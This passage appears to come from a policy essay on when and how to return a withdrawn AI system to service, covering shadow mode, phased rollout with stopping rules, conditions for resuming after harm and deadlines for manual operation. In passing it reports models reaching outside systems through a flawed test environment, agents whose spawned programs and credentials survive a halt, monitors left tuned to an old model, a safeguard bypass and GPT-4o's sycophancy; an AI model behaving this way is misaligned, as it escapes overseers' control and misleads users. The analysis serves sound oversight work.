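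How much of the system's record is still relevant depends on the change. If the agency's engineers correct only the part that reads pay periods, the system's history with other claims remains relevant. A new model could produce a different decision on any claim, but the agency can test it on old claims whose correct outcomes are known. If the new model's decisions match the old one's on 980 of 1,000 claims, staff need to examine only the other 20, because the old outcomes still apply to the rest.

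For an agent, agreement between the old and new models declines as tasks get longer. If the new model chooses the same action as the old one 99% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it will follow the old model's path from start to finish in only about 60% of 50-step tasks.

The safeguards may also be out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe a "model swap discontinuity", in which a company upgrades an agent overnight while its monitors are still adjusted to the old one. The operator should therefore retest the monitors as well as the model.

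### What shadow mode can and cannot show

A withdrawn system comes closest to building a record when it runs in shadow mode, where its outputs have no effect. If the agency ran the repaired system alongside its caseworkers on the 80 claims from weekly earners each day, it would have 800 comparisons after ten working days. Somebody should check the disagreements and also some of the cases where the system and the caseworker agree, because they could both be wrong.

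Live cases can expose problems that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its developers measured the chance that it ranks a random affected infant above a random unaffected one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients in shadow mode. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the developers dealt with these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

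Shadow mode can't show the effects of the system's own actions. An applicant who is refused may appeal, apply again or lose a home, but a shadow refusal never reaches the applicant. The problem is bigger for an agent, because its second action depends on the result of its first. If the first isn't carried out, the agent's later plans will soon assume a situation that doesn't exist.

It also can't show how staff will behave once they rely on the system. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the researchers hid the AI's findings from radiologists. This protected patients from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, but the study therefore couldn't measure that bias. Sánchez lists separate experiments on automation bias, in which clinicians saw the AI's advice. The agency could run its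 own by showing caseworkers some deliberately wrong recommendations for old claims.

*AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a step before studies of patient outcomes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that methods for silent trials vary and that health care has no formal guidance for them. The lead of a project to write such guidance wants these trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until there is an accepted standard, an operator should set its own pass mark before it sees the results.

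### A phased return with stopping rules

The operator can answer the remaining questions only through live use, which exposes people to the risk being measured. A phased return limits how many people are exposed. The table shows one possible plan for the invented system, with a month counted as four weeks.

| Share of work | Duration | Total uses by the end | Upper limit if no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
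| 1% | 1 week | 2,500 | 1,200 per million |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 52,500 | 57 per million |
| 50% | 4 weeks | 552,500 | 5.4 per million |
| 100% | 8 weeks | 2,552,500 | 1.2 per million |

The early stages can detect only a badly broken system. The operator can't require statistical proof that the system is safer than practised staff before bringing it back, because that proof is available only after the system has been doing all the work for almost two months.

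A phased return can prevent most of the harm from a failed repair. Suppose the operator will withdraw the system after one harm in either of the first two stages, or after three harms in the third. A faulty system that causes 20 harms per million would usually cause between one and three before being withdrawn, provided staff notice each one promptly. Without a stopping rule, it would cause about 51 over the fifteen weeks. A sound system that causes 0.83 harms per million would have about a 5% chance of being withdrawn by mistake.

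Which users get a system back first affects what the operator learns. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic took both down for everyone. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that about two and a half weeks later Fable 5 returned for all users, but the more powerful Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations the government had approved. This reduced the chance of misuse. But approved organisations are unlikely to attack the safeguards, so their good experience would be weak evidence for admitting everyone else.

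The agency has a similar choice. Starting with simple claims would protect applicants, but a clean record on those claims wouldn't show that the system can handle weekly earners.

### Conditions for resuming after harm

Carlucci and colleagues propose conditions for resuming use of an AI agent that caused harm while its safeguards were too weak for its abilities. The operator would have to:

1. halt the agent
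2. audit everything it did during that period
3. repair the harm
4. validate the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown.

The agent could resume only then. If it had acted faster than its supervisors could intervene, the operator would also have to change the design so that this couldn't happen again. Carlucci and colleagues derived the conditions by asking how a company could recover from each hazard they had identified. They worked from public documents about AI developers and did not test the conditions at a company.

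An agent can be hard to halt fully, because programs it started may keep running and its saved credentials may still work. The audit depends on the logs. Carlucci and colleagues found that, under developers' published policies, an executive can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete.

Before a system returns, its operator should have found the people affected, stopped any continuing harm and committed the staff to put the rest right. Requiring all the harm to be repaired first would be too strict for many systems. Many victims of the Dutch benefits scandal waited years for compensation. Keeping a sound replacement system off for that long would not have helped them, and it might have delayed other families' payments.

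The last condition is the hardest to meet for a general-purpose model. Anthropic could correct the test environment that had let its models reach outside systems, and it resumed external security tests with new safeguards about a month after pausing them, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). GPT-4o's sycophancy did not come from a single component like this, and nobody can test such a model on everything its users might ask.

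However, these conditions require safeguards that work, which an operator can test for one particular use without explaining why the model failed. The benefit agency could let the system approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. If the system proposes about 200 refusals a day, ten of the twelve caseworkers could decide them all. Whatever was wrong with the model, no applicant would be wrongly refused unless a caseworker had agreed. The agency would still have to check for wrong approvals and for caseworkers who accept the system's proposals without reviewing them. Operators can therefore meet the conditions for many specific uses of a general-purpose model, but not for the model in general.

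### When a system should not come back

Permanent withdrawal makes sense if the next failure could be catastrophic and no independent protection layer would contain it, because the operator can't collect enough evidence to rule that failure out. It also makes sense if people do the work better at an acceptable cost. Repeated failed repairs are another reason, since each weakens the claim that engineers understand the system.

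Keeping a sound system off can also cause harm. If the invented system's true rate is 0.83 harms per million and practised staff cause 1.25, leaving the work to people adds about five harms a year. An operator should therefore usually retire the version that failed but leave open whether a different one could do the task. Operators have little experience to guide this choice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how health organisations retire AI models in practice.

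### A deadline for manual operation

One of the review dates should be a deadline by which the manager has to justify continuing manual operation. Such a deadline could have made Metro justify manual driving once it had replaced the suspect track circuits. The voluntary 2026 US framework for vetting advanced AI models similarly limits the government's review before a model's release to 30 days, which keeps that precaution from continuing by default.

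It is reasonable to place the burden of proof on the system that failed in the first weeks, when nobody knows the cause. This becomes less reasonable once engineers have reproduced the failure and tested a repair, because the human staff may never have had to pass a comparable test. They would need 2.4 million uses without harm to show that their rate of harm is below 1.25 per million.

At the deadline, the manager should therefore compare current estimates of the harm expected from the system and from the staff, using the same definition of harm and equally careful checking. If the system's expected harm is lower, and its next failure couldn't be catastrophic, the manager should start bringing it back in phases, even though its advantage is unproven. If nobody has counted the caseworkers' errors, the agency can't show that the withdrawal is still protecting anyone, and it should start counting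 those errors that day.
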